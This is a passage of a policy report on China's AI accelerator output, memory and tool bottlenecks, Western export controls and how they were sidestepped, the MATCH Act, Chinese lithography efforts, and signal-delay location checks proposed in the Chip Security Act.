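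Limited evidence from customers suggests, by contrast, that production could be higher. *DeepSeek ve Huawei yapay zeka çip tasarımında güçlerini birleştiriyor*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data centre. That is half the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, so either DeepSeek will wait well into 2027 for its chips or production is higher than Epoch AI estimates.

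In a deliberately optimistic case for 2030, Epoch AI assumed that Chinese firms would process 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them (600,000) for HBM, about 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia's estimated output in 2028 is about seven times as large, and its output will presumably have grown by 2030.

This calculation uses a guess for the Ascend 980, a chip due in 2029, of 384 gigabytes of HBM and 16,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which would normally mean 8,000 trillion 8-bit operations. *Huawei становится китайской Nvidia* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, has since given the planned specifications. The memory is the same, but the chip would perform 28,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second and 7,200 trillion 8-bit operations. The new figures lower the H100-equivalent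 estimate by about a tenth because it is based on 8-bit speed, although the chip's 4-bit speed is 75% higher than the guess.

### From scarce memory to slow chips

As long as memory is the scarcest part, an accelerator maker's output is

computing power = usable memory × computing power per gigabyte.

In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and its chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much total computing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's memory advantage to shrink to 11 times by 2028, while its advantage per gigabyte grows to about 9 times. Nvidia would then have about 100 times as much computing power overall, and Huawei's weaker chips would account for nearly as much of that gap as its shortage of memory.

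More memory will not fix the second factor. SMIC's next process should be only 20% denser than its current one, yet Huawei plans to quadruple chip performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. Nearly all of that increase has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and Nvidia is also enlarging its packages.

A faster chip doesn't always help a producer that is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the Ascend 960DT will arrive in the first quarter of 2027. It is twice as fast as the 950DT but carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, three times as much as the smaller version of the 950DT. A given supply of HBM would yield about a third less total computing power in 960DTs than in the smaller 950DTs. Huawei may still prefer the 960DT because large models need the memory, but an official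 who wanted the most total computing power would choose the smaller 950DT.

Huawei could also pair less memory with more logic. SMIC's wafer capacity would then limit production, but Huawei is far from that limit. Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below to be 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At the illustrative defect density used earlier, all 1.07 million Ascend 950s in the 2026 estimate would need about 42,000 wafers, less than one month's capacity.

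The 2028 figures also depend on how much memory Nvidia puts in the Rubin Ultra, a chip it hasn't finished. Early reports said a terabyte, and later ones suggested as little as 192 gigabytes. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. If each chip had more memory, Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte would be much smaller, and Nvidia would make fewer chips from the same memory supply. The gap in 2028 is 32 to 1 instead of 100 to 1 when measured by memory bandwidth, which is how fast the chips can move data in and out of memory.

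### What stacking logic might change

Huawei's long-term plan for faster chips is a technique it calls LogicFolding. The designer splits a circuit between two dies, and the factory stacks them and bonds their tiny copper pads directly. Signals can then take a short vertical path instead of a long wire across the die, which saves power and lets the chip run faster. Stacking also fits more transistors into the same footprint, even though SMIC can't make them any smaller.

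Huawei first used folding in a phone chip. Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* reports Huawei's claim that folding raised transistor density by 53.5%. Huawei also advertises a 41% power saving and a 13% higher clock speed, but Epoch AI points out that these come from different settings, so the chip can't achieve both at once. Huawei folded only the most critical parts of the design, which suggests that folding a whole chip is still difficult.

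Extending die stacking from phone chips to accelerators is hard because of yield and heat. If a factory bonds dies without testing them first, a pair works only if both dies happen to work. If 70% of phone dies work, about half of the pairs would. At the same defect density, only about 1% of pairs of 800 mm² dies would work. Huawei's current accelerator dies are smaller, at 400 mm², and about 12% of untested pairs would work. Testing the dies and bonding only good ones would nearly triple the number of working pairs, but the factory would have to place each die individually. A phone chip produces perhaps 10 watts of heat, while an accelerator produces hundreds, and the upper die makes the lower one harder to cool.

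Huawei plans to fold an Ascend chip for the first time in 2030, with the 990. In 2031 it aims to reach 400 million transistors per square millimetre, a density equivalent to that of a 1.4 nm process. Two full layers of its 2025 process would give only about 310 million, so Huawei would need more layers, denser circuits or both. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack logic in 2028, on a much finer process.

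Huawei's density figures overstate LogicFolding's importance for an agreement that limits total computing power, because they count the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. SMIC still has to print both layers, so a wafer yields no more transistors than before, and bonding the layers ruins some of them. The gain in total output would come mainly from pairing more arithmetic capacity with each gigabyte of scarce memory.

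Stacking memory on logic might matter more. An ordinary chip gets its data through its edges, and doubling a die's width quadruples its area but only doubles its edge. Memory bonded to the face of the die could supply the whole surface. Huawei is working on related methods for memory itself. 聯合新聞網's *華為攻HBM晶片叫陣韓廠 明年新一款高頻寬記憶體產品將亮相* reports that Huawei will present an HBM design at a conference in San Francisco in February 2027, with five bonded layers and 4,096 data connections, twice as many as the current HBM4 standard. A conference paper shows that engineers have a design, but volume production could be years away.

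### Other forecasts

Two analyses from late 2025 reached rather different numbers. Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis published one in September. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote the other, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, in December to argue against selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China. McGuire used one scenario based on the higher public estimates and another with twice that output.

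| Forecast of Huawei's units | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only after 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | none |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 800,000 | 1.5 million | none |

McGuire describes 800,000 units in 2025 as double the highest public estimates, but Patel and colleagues had published almost exactly that number three months earlier. He credits SemiAnalysis with a forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. SemiAnalysis's September article gives a similar figure for 2026, so he may have the year wrong. His high case is therefore closer to the later estimates than his median case is, at least for 2025.

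The forecast by Patel and colleagues for 2026 was apparently close for chips with Chinese HBM, which Epoch AI puts at 240,000. But Huawei shipped about twice that many chips in the first six months of the year, because it still had foreign memory and had designed a chip that didn't use HBM. A forecast based on the supply of one scarce part can fail when the producer finds a way to use a worse one.

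All three agree that Huawei is far behind Nvidia. In McGuire's high case, Huawei's total computing power falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even though the number of chips Huawei makes grows fivefold.

### Chinese designers besides Huawei

Estimates of Huawei's output alone understate Chinese production. According to *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026), customers in China received 2.008 million accelerators in the first half of 2026, and nine of the eleven Chinese makers that IDC tracks shipped more than they had a year earlier. Nvidia had 34% of the market and Huawei 28%. Alibaba's T-Head had 7%, or about 140,000 chips, and Cambricon, an independent designer, had 5%, or about 100,000. Baidu's Kunlunxin had 4% and the chipmaker Hygon 3%.

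Huawei and these four companies together shipped about 940,000 chips in six months. IDC counts chips by designer, so some may contain dies made in foreign foundries. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* describes Chinese designers looking for domestic suppliers after a new American rule took effect on 19 November. How much output they lose will depend partly on whether Chinese factories have spare capacity.

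Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the AI computing power China produces, which would put the national total for 2026 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Huawei makes only about 60% of the chips from these five companies, which is consistent with the 80% assumption if the other companies' chips are slower on average. If they are not, the national total is higher.

The smaller designers are growing quickly from a low base. Global Times reports that MetaX's third-quarter revenue, for example, was more than four times its level a year earlier. The newspaper also cites a TrendForce forecast that shipments of high-end AI chips in China will reach 5 million in 2026, up 83%, but it doesn't say how many will come from foreign companies. All these designers compete with Huawei for the same Chinese HBM, so their growth will not simply add to Huawei's.

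### Could China catch up sooner?

Some Chinese observers think the gap is closing faster. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology institute in Beijing, says in Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that the gap with the international frontier is "no longer wide". He cites progress at 14 nm and 7 nm, Chinese lithography machines in mass production, and Huawei's Tau Scaling Law, which includes LogicFolding and is an approach to cutting the time that chips and systems take to move and process data.

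The lithography claim is weaker than it sounds, because the platform that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment displayed in November can't replace imported water-immersion machines. The toolmaker says its machines have helped to produce more than 10 million wafers, but this platform is dry, with air instead of water between lens and wafer. A lens in air can't have a numerical aperture above 1, so even with 193-nanometre light, a single exposure can't print dense lines narrower than about 48 nanometres. The best imported immersion machines can print 36-nanometre lines. A dry scanner can still print the coarser layers of an accelerator, which frees the imported machines for the fine ones.

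SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told reporters that the industry expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028, and that computing chips may remain scarce after that.

There is better evidence that China can already build large systems from its own chips. In July 2026, Sugon put into operation a cluster that it says can support more than 100,000 accelerators, with Chinese-designed chips, storage and networking. Huawei is also ahead of schedule on at least one product, the Ascend 960, which its 2025 roadmap had planned for the last quarter of 2027. China is still not close to Nvidia's total output, but these developments make it hard to argue that Chinese chips are too few or too poor to run serious AI work.

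### A small share can be a large number

Most of these forecasts compare Huawei with Nvidia because they are about competition or export policy. An inspector needs to know how many chips exist. A company with 1% of its rival's output is a weak competitor, but it can still make a lot of chips if the rival's output is very large.

McGuire calculates that even in his high case, Huawei could build only about 600 of its planned SuperPod systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable racks. He presents this as proof of Huawei's weakness, but 600 SuperPods would still contain nearly 5 million accelerators, since each connects 8,192 chips, equivalent to roughly 4,100 H100s.

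Comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's can also hide Huawei's growth. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM rises about eightfold between 2026 and 2028, but it goes from only about 0.5% to 1% of Nvidia's output because Nvidia's production more than quadruples. If Nvidia stopped growing, that percentage would be higher even though Huawei had made the same number of chips.

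## How far do controls on chipmaking tools, memory and foundries limit production?

Chinese companies would make far more accelerators if they could freely buy chipmaking machines and memory chips. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict those purchases, which is the main reason Huawei runs short of fast memory and SMIC prints fine circuits with older scanners. The controls have reduced output by less than they could have, because buyers often had time to stockpile or could order through companies not on any government's restricted list.

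### How the rules work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the American rules. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two levels of control. Sellers need a licence to supply a few of the most advanced tools, such as EUV scanners, to any buyer in China. For most other tools, the restrictions apply only to companies on BIS's Entity List and to fabs that make advanced chips, so other Chinese companies can buy the same machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, SMIC since 2020 and the memory maker YMTC since 2022.

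BIS introduced its tool controls in three main rounds. In October 2022, it restricted tools for fabs that make logic chips at 14 or 16 nm and below, or DRAM with a half-pitch (half the spacing between lines in the memory array) of 18 nm or less. It also barred Americans from servicing equipment in those fabs. In October 2023, it added more types of tools, including several for depositing metals and thin films, and changed the way companies calculate half-pitch. The December 2024 round restricted high-bandwidth memory itself. When a House committee took up a new bill on the subject in April 2026, BIS had made no substantive update since then, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

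American law can also cover a machine built in another country. BIS can require a licence if more than 25% of the machine's value comes from controlled US parts. It can also require one under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which covers goods made with American technology or software, or in a plant that depends on them. Nearly every advanced chipmaking tool would fall under this rule if BIS applied it fully. But Patel and colleagues noted in 2025 that BIS routinely exempts Dutch and Japanese companies because their governments have their own export controls.

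Japan and the Netherlands have copied only part of the American system. The Dutch stopped ASML from selling EUV machines to China in 2019 and extended licensing to its best DUV machines in 2023. The Dutch still let certain Chinese firms buy the NXT:1980i to make older chips, as the Foundation for American Innovation (2025) told Congress, although that scanner is good enough for 7 nm logic. Both countries have mostly matched the American list of tools restricted for all of China, but not the Entity List or the rules on advanced fabs. When they do follow a new American control, they may take six months, and Chinese fabs use that time to place rush orders.

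American controls differ most from Dutch and Japanese ones in servicing. Chipmaking tools need constant calibration, repairs and new parts, and toolmakers keep staff at their customers' fabs for this work. The American firms KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials may not do this work in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may, even on machines they could no longer sell there.

### The TSMC dies and the memory stockpile

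A foundry makes chips from other companies' designs, so controls on foundries work only if the foundry knows who its customer really is. In October 2024, researchers found a logic die made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, although US rules had barred Huawei from using TSMC since 2020. According to a 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, TSMC had made nearly three million of these dies for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that ordered them as its own product and passed them to Huawei. Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million.

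Each Ascend 910C uses two of these dies, so 2.9 million dies would fill 1.45 million packages. If 80% of the packages worked, Huawei would have about 1.16 million chips, or roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents. That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's entire output in 2026.

BIS responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which requires foundries to check advanced orders from Chinese designers more carefully. Designers that BIS has not approved can still order 14 or 16 nm chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion), and a separate exception covers chips without high-bandwidth memory. The committee argues that a designer could stay within these exceptions and still get a chip faster than US export rules allow, and it wants BIS to remove the exceptions.

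The control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) failed because of its timing. BIS announced it on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Patel and colleagues calculate that Samsung sent 7 million HBM stacks to China between those dates, out of 11.4 million it supplied in total. Officials and the press had already discussed the restriction for months, and Samsung had spare memory because it had failed to win orders from Western accelerator makers.

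Seven million stacks of high-bandwidth memory are enough for 875,000 Ascend 910C packages. CXMT would need three and a half years to make that many stacks at the rate Patel and colleagues expected for 2026. Stacks from other suppliers brought the stockpile to 13 million. Huawei could build 1.45 million packages from its TSMC dies, which would require 11.6 million stacks, so it had acquired roughly matching quantities of dies and memory before the rules stopped it.

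These stockpiles delayed the effect of the controls by about two years. Huawei could still build 910Cs in 2026 with memory it could no longer legally import. Its output in 2025 would therefore have made the memory control look useless.

### Listed and unlisted fabs

SMIC has two neighbouring fabs connected by a wafer bridge, an enclosed overhead track that carries wafers automatically between them. The two can operate as a single fab, but US regulators treat them separately. One is on the Entity List and makes advanced logic. SMIC says the other runs only older processes, so that fab could import many tools that the listed one couldn't. Patel and colleagues consider it obvious that the fabs share equipment, but their evidence is the bridge and the site's layout. Nobody has published records of wafers from the listed fab being processed on the other fab's tools.

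They found similar neighbours elsewhere. Pengjin, an unlisted start-up linked to Huawei, was building its cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced logic. BIS probably can't keep up with this by adding names, since registering a new company takes less time than preparing a listing. The House Select Committee on the CCP gives the more recent example of Huali Microelectronics, which Reuters reported was preparing a 7 nm line in Shanghai. At the time of the committee's report, neither the United States nor its allies had restricted that fab. It may have all the tools it needs by the time they agree that it is advanced.

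On-site checks could help, but American officials need China's permission for each visit. They can wait weeks or months for it, and Chinese security staff escort them.

A small change in a definition can take production outside the controls, just as a new company name can. CXMT's memory had a half-pitch of 18 nm, which put it under the October 2022 controls. A year later, BIS introduced a new formula that put the same memory's half-pitch just above the limit, and CXMT renamed its process "19 nm" without changing how it made the chips.

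The unrestricted sales were very large. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Chinese companies spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from major foreign toolmakers, and five companies already under US restrictions were among those toolmakers' top customers between 2022 and 2024. China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* gives lower figures, 15% and 40%, but these are shares of all ASML's equipment sales, including EUV machines that China can't buy.

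### What can the scanners already in China print?

The same article cites an estimate of at least 340 DUV machines in Chinese fabs, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Nick Brown, co-founder of the think tank Center for Technology and Statecraft, said in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* that China imported about 90 immersion scanners a year in 2024 and 2025. The two figures are consistent, because adding 180 machines to a fleet of 160 would slightly more than double it.

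A rough calculation shows how few of these machines an accelerator programme needs. Suppose that an immersion scanner exposes 250 wafers an hour, that it does useful work for half the hours in a year, and that a 7 nm wafer needs 40 immersion exposures. These are round numbers chosen for illustration. The scanner could then complete

250 × 8,760 × 0.5 ÷ 40 ≈ 27,000 wafers a year,

or about 2,300 a month. With the illustrative defect density and packaging losses used earlier, 100,000 accelerators with small dies need about 3,900 wafers, which would occupy one scanner for less than two months. SMIC's estimated 45,000 advanced wafers a month would need about 20 scanners. A real fab needs more, partly because machines sit idle while others catch up, but even twice that number would be only about an eighth of the Chinese fleet.

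Stopping further sales therefore can't prevent China from making accelerators, but it can limit how far Chinese production grows in the long run. Brown's group estimated that even if China built its own etching and deposition tools and used every scanner it already has for AI chips, its production would be only around a tenth of American production through 2035. If China kept importing scanners at the recent rate, it could nearly match American production within ten years in some scenarios, although those also require American growth to slow.

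Even so, a tenth of Nvidia's forecast output for 2028 would be about 10 million H100-equivalents. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, likewise concludes that the fleet will almost certainly be able to print millions of high-end chips. Brown uses his result to argue that the United States can keep a large lead. For inspectors, it also means that even a complete ban on new scanners would still allow the production of millions of non-compliant accelerators.

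### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress want to replace the buyer-by-buyer approach with countrywide controls on China. Their bill, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, was introduced in the House on 2 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026. Its sponsors hope to attach it to the annual defence bill, and *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a spokeswoman for one of them expected this to happen.

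Under the committee's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), US agencies would list the Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, and the tools and parts that China can't make in volume at comparable quality, within 90 days of enactment. Diplomats would ask the allies to restrict those tools for all of China, apart from existing fabs that foreign companies own and run there. After 240 days, with one possible extension of up to 60, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to the tools of any ally that had not done so. The Senate version allows 150 days, plus an extension of up to 90.

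Two provisions would make the bill much broader than today's rules. The threshold for American content would fall from 25% to zero, so a single controlled American part would bring a Dutch machine under US law. Servicing at advanced Chinese fabs, including remote diagnosis, software updates and training, would need a licence. The controls would also apply to Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to Chinese toolmakers that want foreign parts for their own machines.

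ChinaTalk describes the resulting controls as almost immutable because no president could relax them alone, but under the committee's text, the act would expire after five years.

The Dutch government opposes the US MATCH Act because it considers the bill's reach into Dutch exports unacceptable and prefers to decide licences case by case, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The bill would also expose ASML to conflicting laws. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that China adopted decrees this year threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

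A ban on servicing could reduce output sooner than a ban on sales. CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+, but those machines will need parts and maintenance once they are running. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a servicing ban would leave Chinese fabs severely handicapped, if not inoperable, within six months, while IO+ expects yields to decline within 12 to 18 months.

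Both forecasts may underestimate what Chinese fabs can do for themselves. ChinaTalk points out that most of the engineers who service ASML and Tokyo Electron machines in China are Chinese, and they could keep doing the same work for another employer. Parts would be harder to replace. DUV scanners wear out their laser components, which come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton in Japan, and it is unclear whether the Chinese firm RSLaser could supply substitutes of the same quality. But the *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that Chinese fabs were already upgrading older ASML machines with second-hand parts and outside engineers, well enough to keep making 7 nm chips. Output seems more likely to fall gradually than to stop suddenly, although nobody has ever withdrawn service from a fleet of this size.

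### Can China replace the machines?

China's progress varies greatly by type of tool.

| Tool | What China can buy abroad | Chinese version in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Etching and deposition | Much of the range, but not for listed buyers or, from US firms, for advanced fabs | In production use, generally slower |
| Immersion DUV scanners | Older models such as the NXT:1980i | About 5 machines planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027 |
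| EUV scanners | None | Prototype, no known working chips |

Chinese toolmakers are furthest along in etching and deposition. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese tools in these categories are at or near the standard that advanced chips require, though they may process fewer wafers an hour, and China couldn't quickly build enough of them to replace its foreign ones. The broker Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of all chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Those sales can include tools for simple chips, so the increase doesn't show how much of a 7 nm line China could equip by itself.

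Huawei has invested in closing the remaining gaps. Patel and colleagues report that by September 2025 it had bought more than $9 billion of tools, both to equip its own fabs and to copy. Its toolmaker SiCarrier had raised $2.8 billion by then. Chinese toolmakers can also learn from foreign machines that are still in use, because fabs often install a domestic tool beside the foreign one and run the same experiments on both. This gives the domestic maker data for calibration.

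Lithography is harder. *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (James, 2026) cites a July report by the news site The Information that a state-backed company would deliver the first Chinese immersion scanners this year to SMIC, CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong. Reuters identified the company as Aishengna, according to *중국 다음 굴기는 EUV...'中 맨해튼 프로젝트' 재조명* (최). Aishengna has absorbed lithography teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment and from an affiliate of SiCarrier.

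The deliveries of Chinese immersion scanners are consistent with a June prediction by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that China would reach commercial-scale production of these machines in the mid-2030s. The news prompted claims that sceptics had been proved wrong, and ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasted the forecast with deliveries starting a few months later. But about 25 machines over two years is a small number compared with the 90 that China imports in one year, or the roughly 130 immersion scanners that ASML planned to ship in 2026. The Chinese machines are also behind ASML's in performance and reliability and need more testing. JPMorgan analysts quoted by 최 also point out that a scanner for volume production has to keep its accuracy and speed through thousands of wafer runs.

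Chinese scanners also depend on foreign parts. Some critical parts come from Japan, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, and late deliveries by Chinese suppliers are holding back output this year. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the flagship Chinese DUV machine uses lenses from the German firm Zeiss, which sells them only to ASML. If that report is right, foreign governments could still slow Chinese scanner production by controlling parts, which is one purpose of the MATCH Act's provision on Chinese toolmakers.

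The most ambitious project is an EUV machine. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* summarises a December 2025 Reuters report that scientists in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year with help from former ASML engineers, partly by copying ASML's technology and reusing parts from old machines. The prototype filled almost a whole factory floor and generated EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In October 2026, Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China is developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

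Commercial EUV machines need a light source of roughly 250 watts or more. In October, a Shanghai start-up presented a source that it says is 90% Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts its output at 15 watts and mass production three to five years away. A wafer has to absorb a certain amount of light for the pattern to form, so with the same optics, exposure at 15 watts would take about 17 times as long as at 250 watts.

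The optics are another problem. EUV light doesn't pass through glass, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors, and the Chinese institute that makes them is still behind Zeiss in accuracy. Ahn Jin-ho, a specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks a one-off demonstration is possible but volume production within a decade is unlikely. He points out in The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* that Nikon and Canon, which once dominated lithography, never managed to build a commercial EUV machine. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at SemiAnalysis, is less sceptical. He thinks the only open question is how long China will take, because it knows that the technology works and can study existing machines.

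### Do controls buy time or speed up self-sufficiency?

Supporters of the controls argue that they have delayed China by years. Patel and colleagues estimate that even the partial controls on tools left SMIC about five years behind TSMC in 2024. Industry insiders estimate that about 40% of the advanced chips SMIC prints with older scanners are usable, compared with the usual 80%. In 2025, Patel and colleagues also estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were no obstacle, compared with 300,000 using Chinese memory alone.

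That comparison exaggerates the effect, since Huawei is now expected to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026. That is still far below 5 million, though, and many of those chips are slower than a 910C. So unless the estimate of 5 million is badly wrong, the memory control has considerably reduced Huawei's computing power.

Opponents answer that each restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to replace foreign suppliers. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made this argument against the MATCH Act in October. Hindustan Times adds that sales to China help pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead. It also says that a ban on servicing would probably hand ASML's machines in China to Aishengna, which could hire the local engineers and take the machines apart. Chinese toolmakers have grown rapidly since 2021, which fits the opponents' view.

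The growth in local sales also fits the view that China would have developed its own tools anyway. Beijing named lithography as a strategic technology in its 2006 long-term science plan, and *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the drive for self-sufficiency predates the American controls. Selling tools to China can also speed up imitation, because Chinese firms learn from the machines they buy. The CSIS paper does report that China's third state chip fund made chipmaking equipment a priority after the controls became stricter. This is better evidence than local sales growth that the controls sped up China's efforts, though it shows spending rather than working machines.

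The two sides are often talking about different effects, and both can be real. Suppose that a state could make 2 million accelerators a year with imported tools. A ban halves its output but leads it to develop its own tools after 8 years instead of 12. At that point it has made 8 million chips instead of 16 million. If its new tools then let it make 2 million a year, its total stays 8 million below what it would have been without the ban. The ban would increase the total only if the domestic industry eventually became larger than the one built on imports. However, foreign governments would lose their influence over production four years earlier.

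Whether that is a good exchange depends on when an agreement should start and how long it should last. A smaller stock of chips is useful if inspectors begin work in the next few years. The earlier independence would matter more if an agreement relied for decades on the threat of cutting off tools.

Comparing types of tools would give better evidence. If bans cause substitution, Chinese tools should advance fastest in the categories that foreign firms stopped selling, after allowing for how difficult each tool is to make. The record so far is mixed. China's EUV project dates from around the time of the 2019 ban, which supports the argument that bans speed up Chinese toolmaking. But China was developing its own immersion scanners while importing 90 a year, so a complete ban wasn't necessary to start that work.

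The most useful measurements would come from inside the fabs, such as how many layers of a 7 nm chip a Chinese scanner prints in regular production, how many wafers it completes a day, how often it breaks down, and how many of its parts are imported. If those figures improved quickly after a control took effect, and faster than in tool categories without controls, the argument that controls accelerate China's own toolmaking would be much stronger. A demonstration of EUV light or a delivery ceremony would be weak evidence for it.

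Estimates of current output are also uncertain. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites an official US estimate that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI's later estimate is four times as high. An official who relied on the lower figure would have greatly overestimated the shortage, and so how well the controls were working.

### Fewer chips, but no verification feature

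All of these controls limit the number and speed of the accelerators a state can make, but none requires a verification feature. A scanner licence depends on the machine, the buyer and the chips the fab makes. The memory rule depends on the memory's performance, and the foundry rule on the designer and the number of transistors. If a tighter control halved Huawei's production, the remaining chips would have the same security functions as before, and Huawei would still hold the keys.

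The foundry rule would be the easiest existing control to extend. Foundries already have to examine a Chinese designer's order before they accept it, so a government could also require them to confirm that the layout includes the security circuits. This requirement would apply only to chips made outside China, and the tighter American rule that took effect on 19 November has already led Chinese designers to look for domestic suppliers. If they move their orders to SMIC, no foreign foundry will see the layouts.

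Tool controls involve a similar trade-off. ASML's service staff visit Chinese fabs regularly, so the company probably knows more than any government about where its scanners are and whether they are running. A servicing ban might reduce how many chips these fabs can make, but it would also remove one of the few outside sources of information about the fabs.

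## What happens when the verification feature is a condition of buying foreign chips?

A country that sells finished accelerators can refuse to export any chip that lacks a verification feature. The buyer then has a reason to accept the feature, because the chip is better than any it could get at home. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), the first US bill on the subject, also raised the possibility that such features could allow looser export controls and larger shipments to more countries.

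A location check is the verification feature closest to use. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) includes it among methods that governments or exporters could introduce in about a year, and suggests that checks developed for export rules could later serve an international agreement on AI.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A signal-delay check uses a chip's reply time to calculate its maximum distance from a trusted server. For example, an exporter might sell chips to a data centre in southern Malaysia and run a server in Singapore. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. A reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip less than 750 kilometres away, which rules out China. The real margin is larger, because light in optical fibre travels at only about two-thirds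 of its speed in a vacuum.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so a fast reply can prove that the chip is near a server. A slow reply proves very little, because the chip could be in China or in Malaysia behind a congested network. The proof also holds only if nobody has copied the secret key out of the chip, since the check locates whatever holds the key.

Delay is also a poor guide to a chip's location near a border. Hong Kong and Shenzhen are next to each other, and ordinary variation in network traffic changes the delay by much more than the few microseconds that separate them.

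Avellar notes that the method reveals little during shipping and storage, because a chip in a crate doesn't respond. Avellar suggests using the method for routine monitoring, with a video walkthrough or a site visit when something looks wrong. Site visits are expensive, though, and an owner could stage a video or fake one with AI.

### The Chip Security Act

The bill has become weaker since Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version 42–0 in March 2026, days after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with smuggling (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026). In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a similar text as an amendment to the defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

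| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| What exporters must provide | Location verification on every covered chip | A mechanism that can reveal diversion, which may be an audit, an attestation by a trusted company or a signal-delay check |
| Stronger features later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
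| Checks on what chips compute | Commerce must study them | Not mentioned |
| Off-switches and new hardware | Commerce must study ways to alter stolen chips | Commerce need not require an off-switch or, for location checks, any physical change to the chip |
| Waiver for US competitiveness | None | Yes |

The House text would accept "periodic" audits. Rehman objects that they wouldn't have to be random or unannounced, so an owner would have time to move chips before the auditors arrive.

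The House text would cover exported chips but exempt those used in the United States. It would also exempt foundries, unless they designed the chip themselves. So it would not require a foreign foundry to check a customer's layout, though the foundry is well placed to do so.

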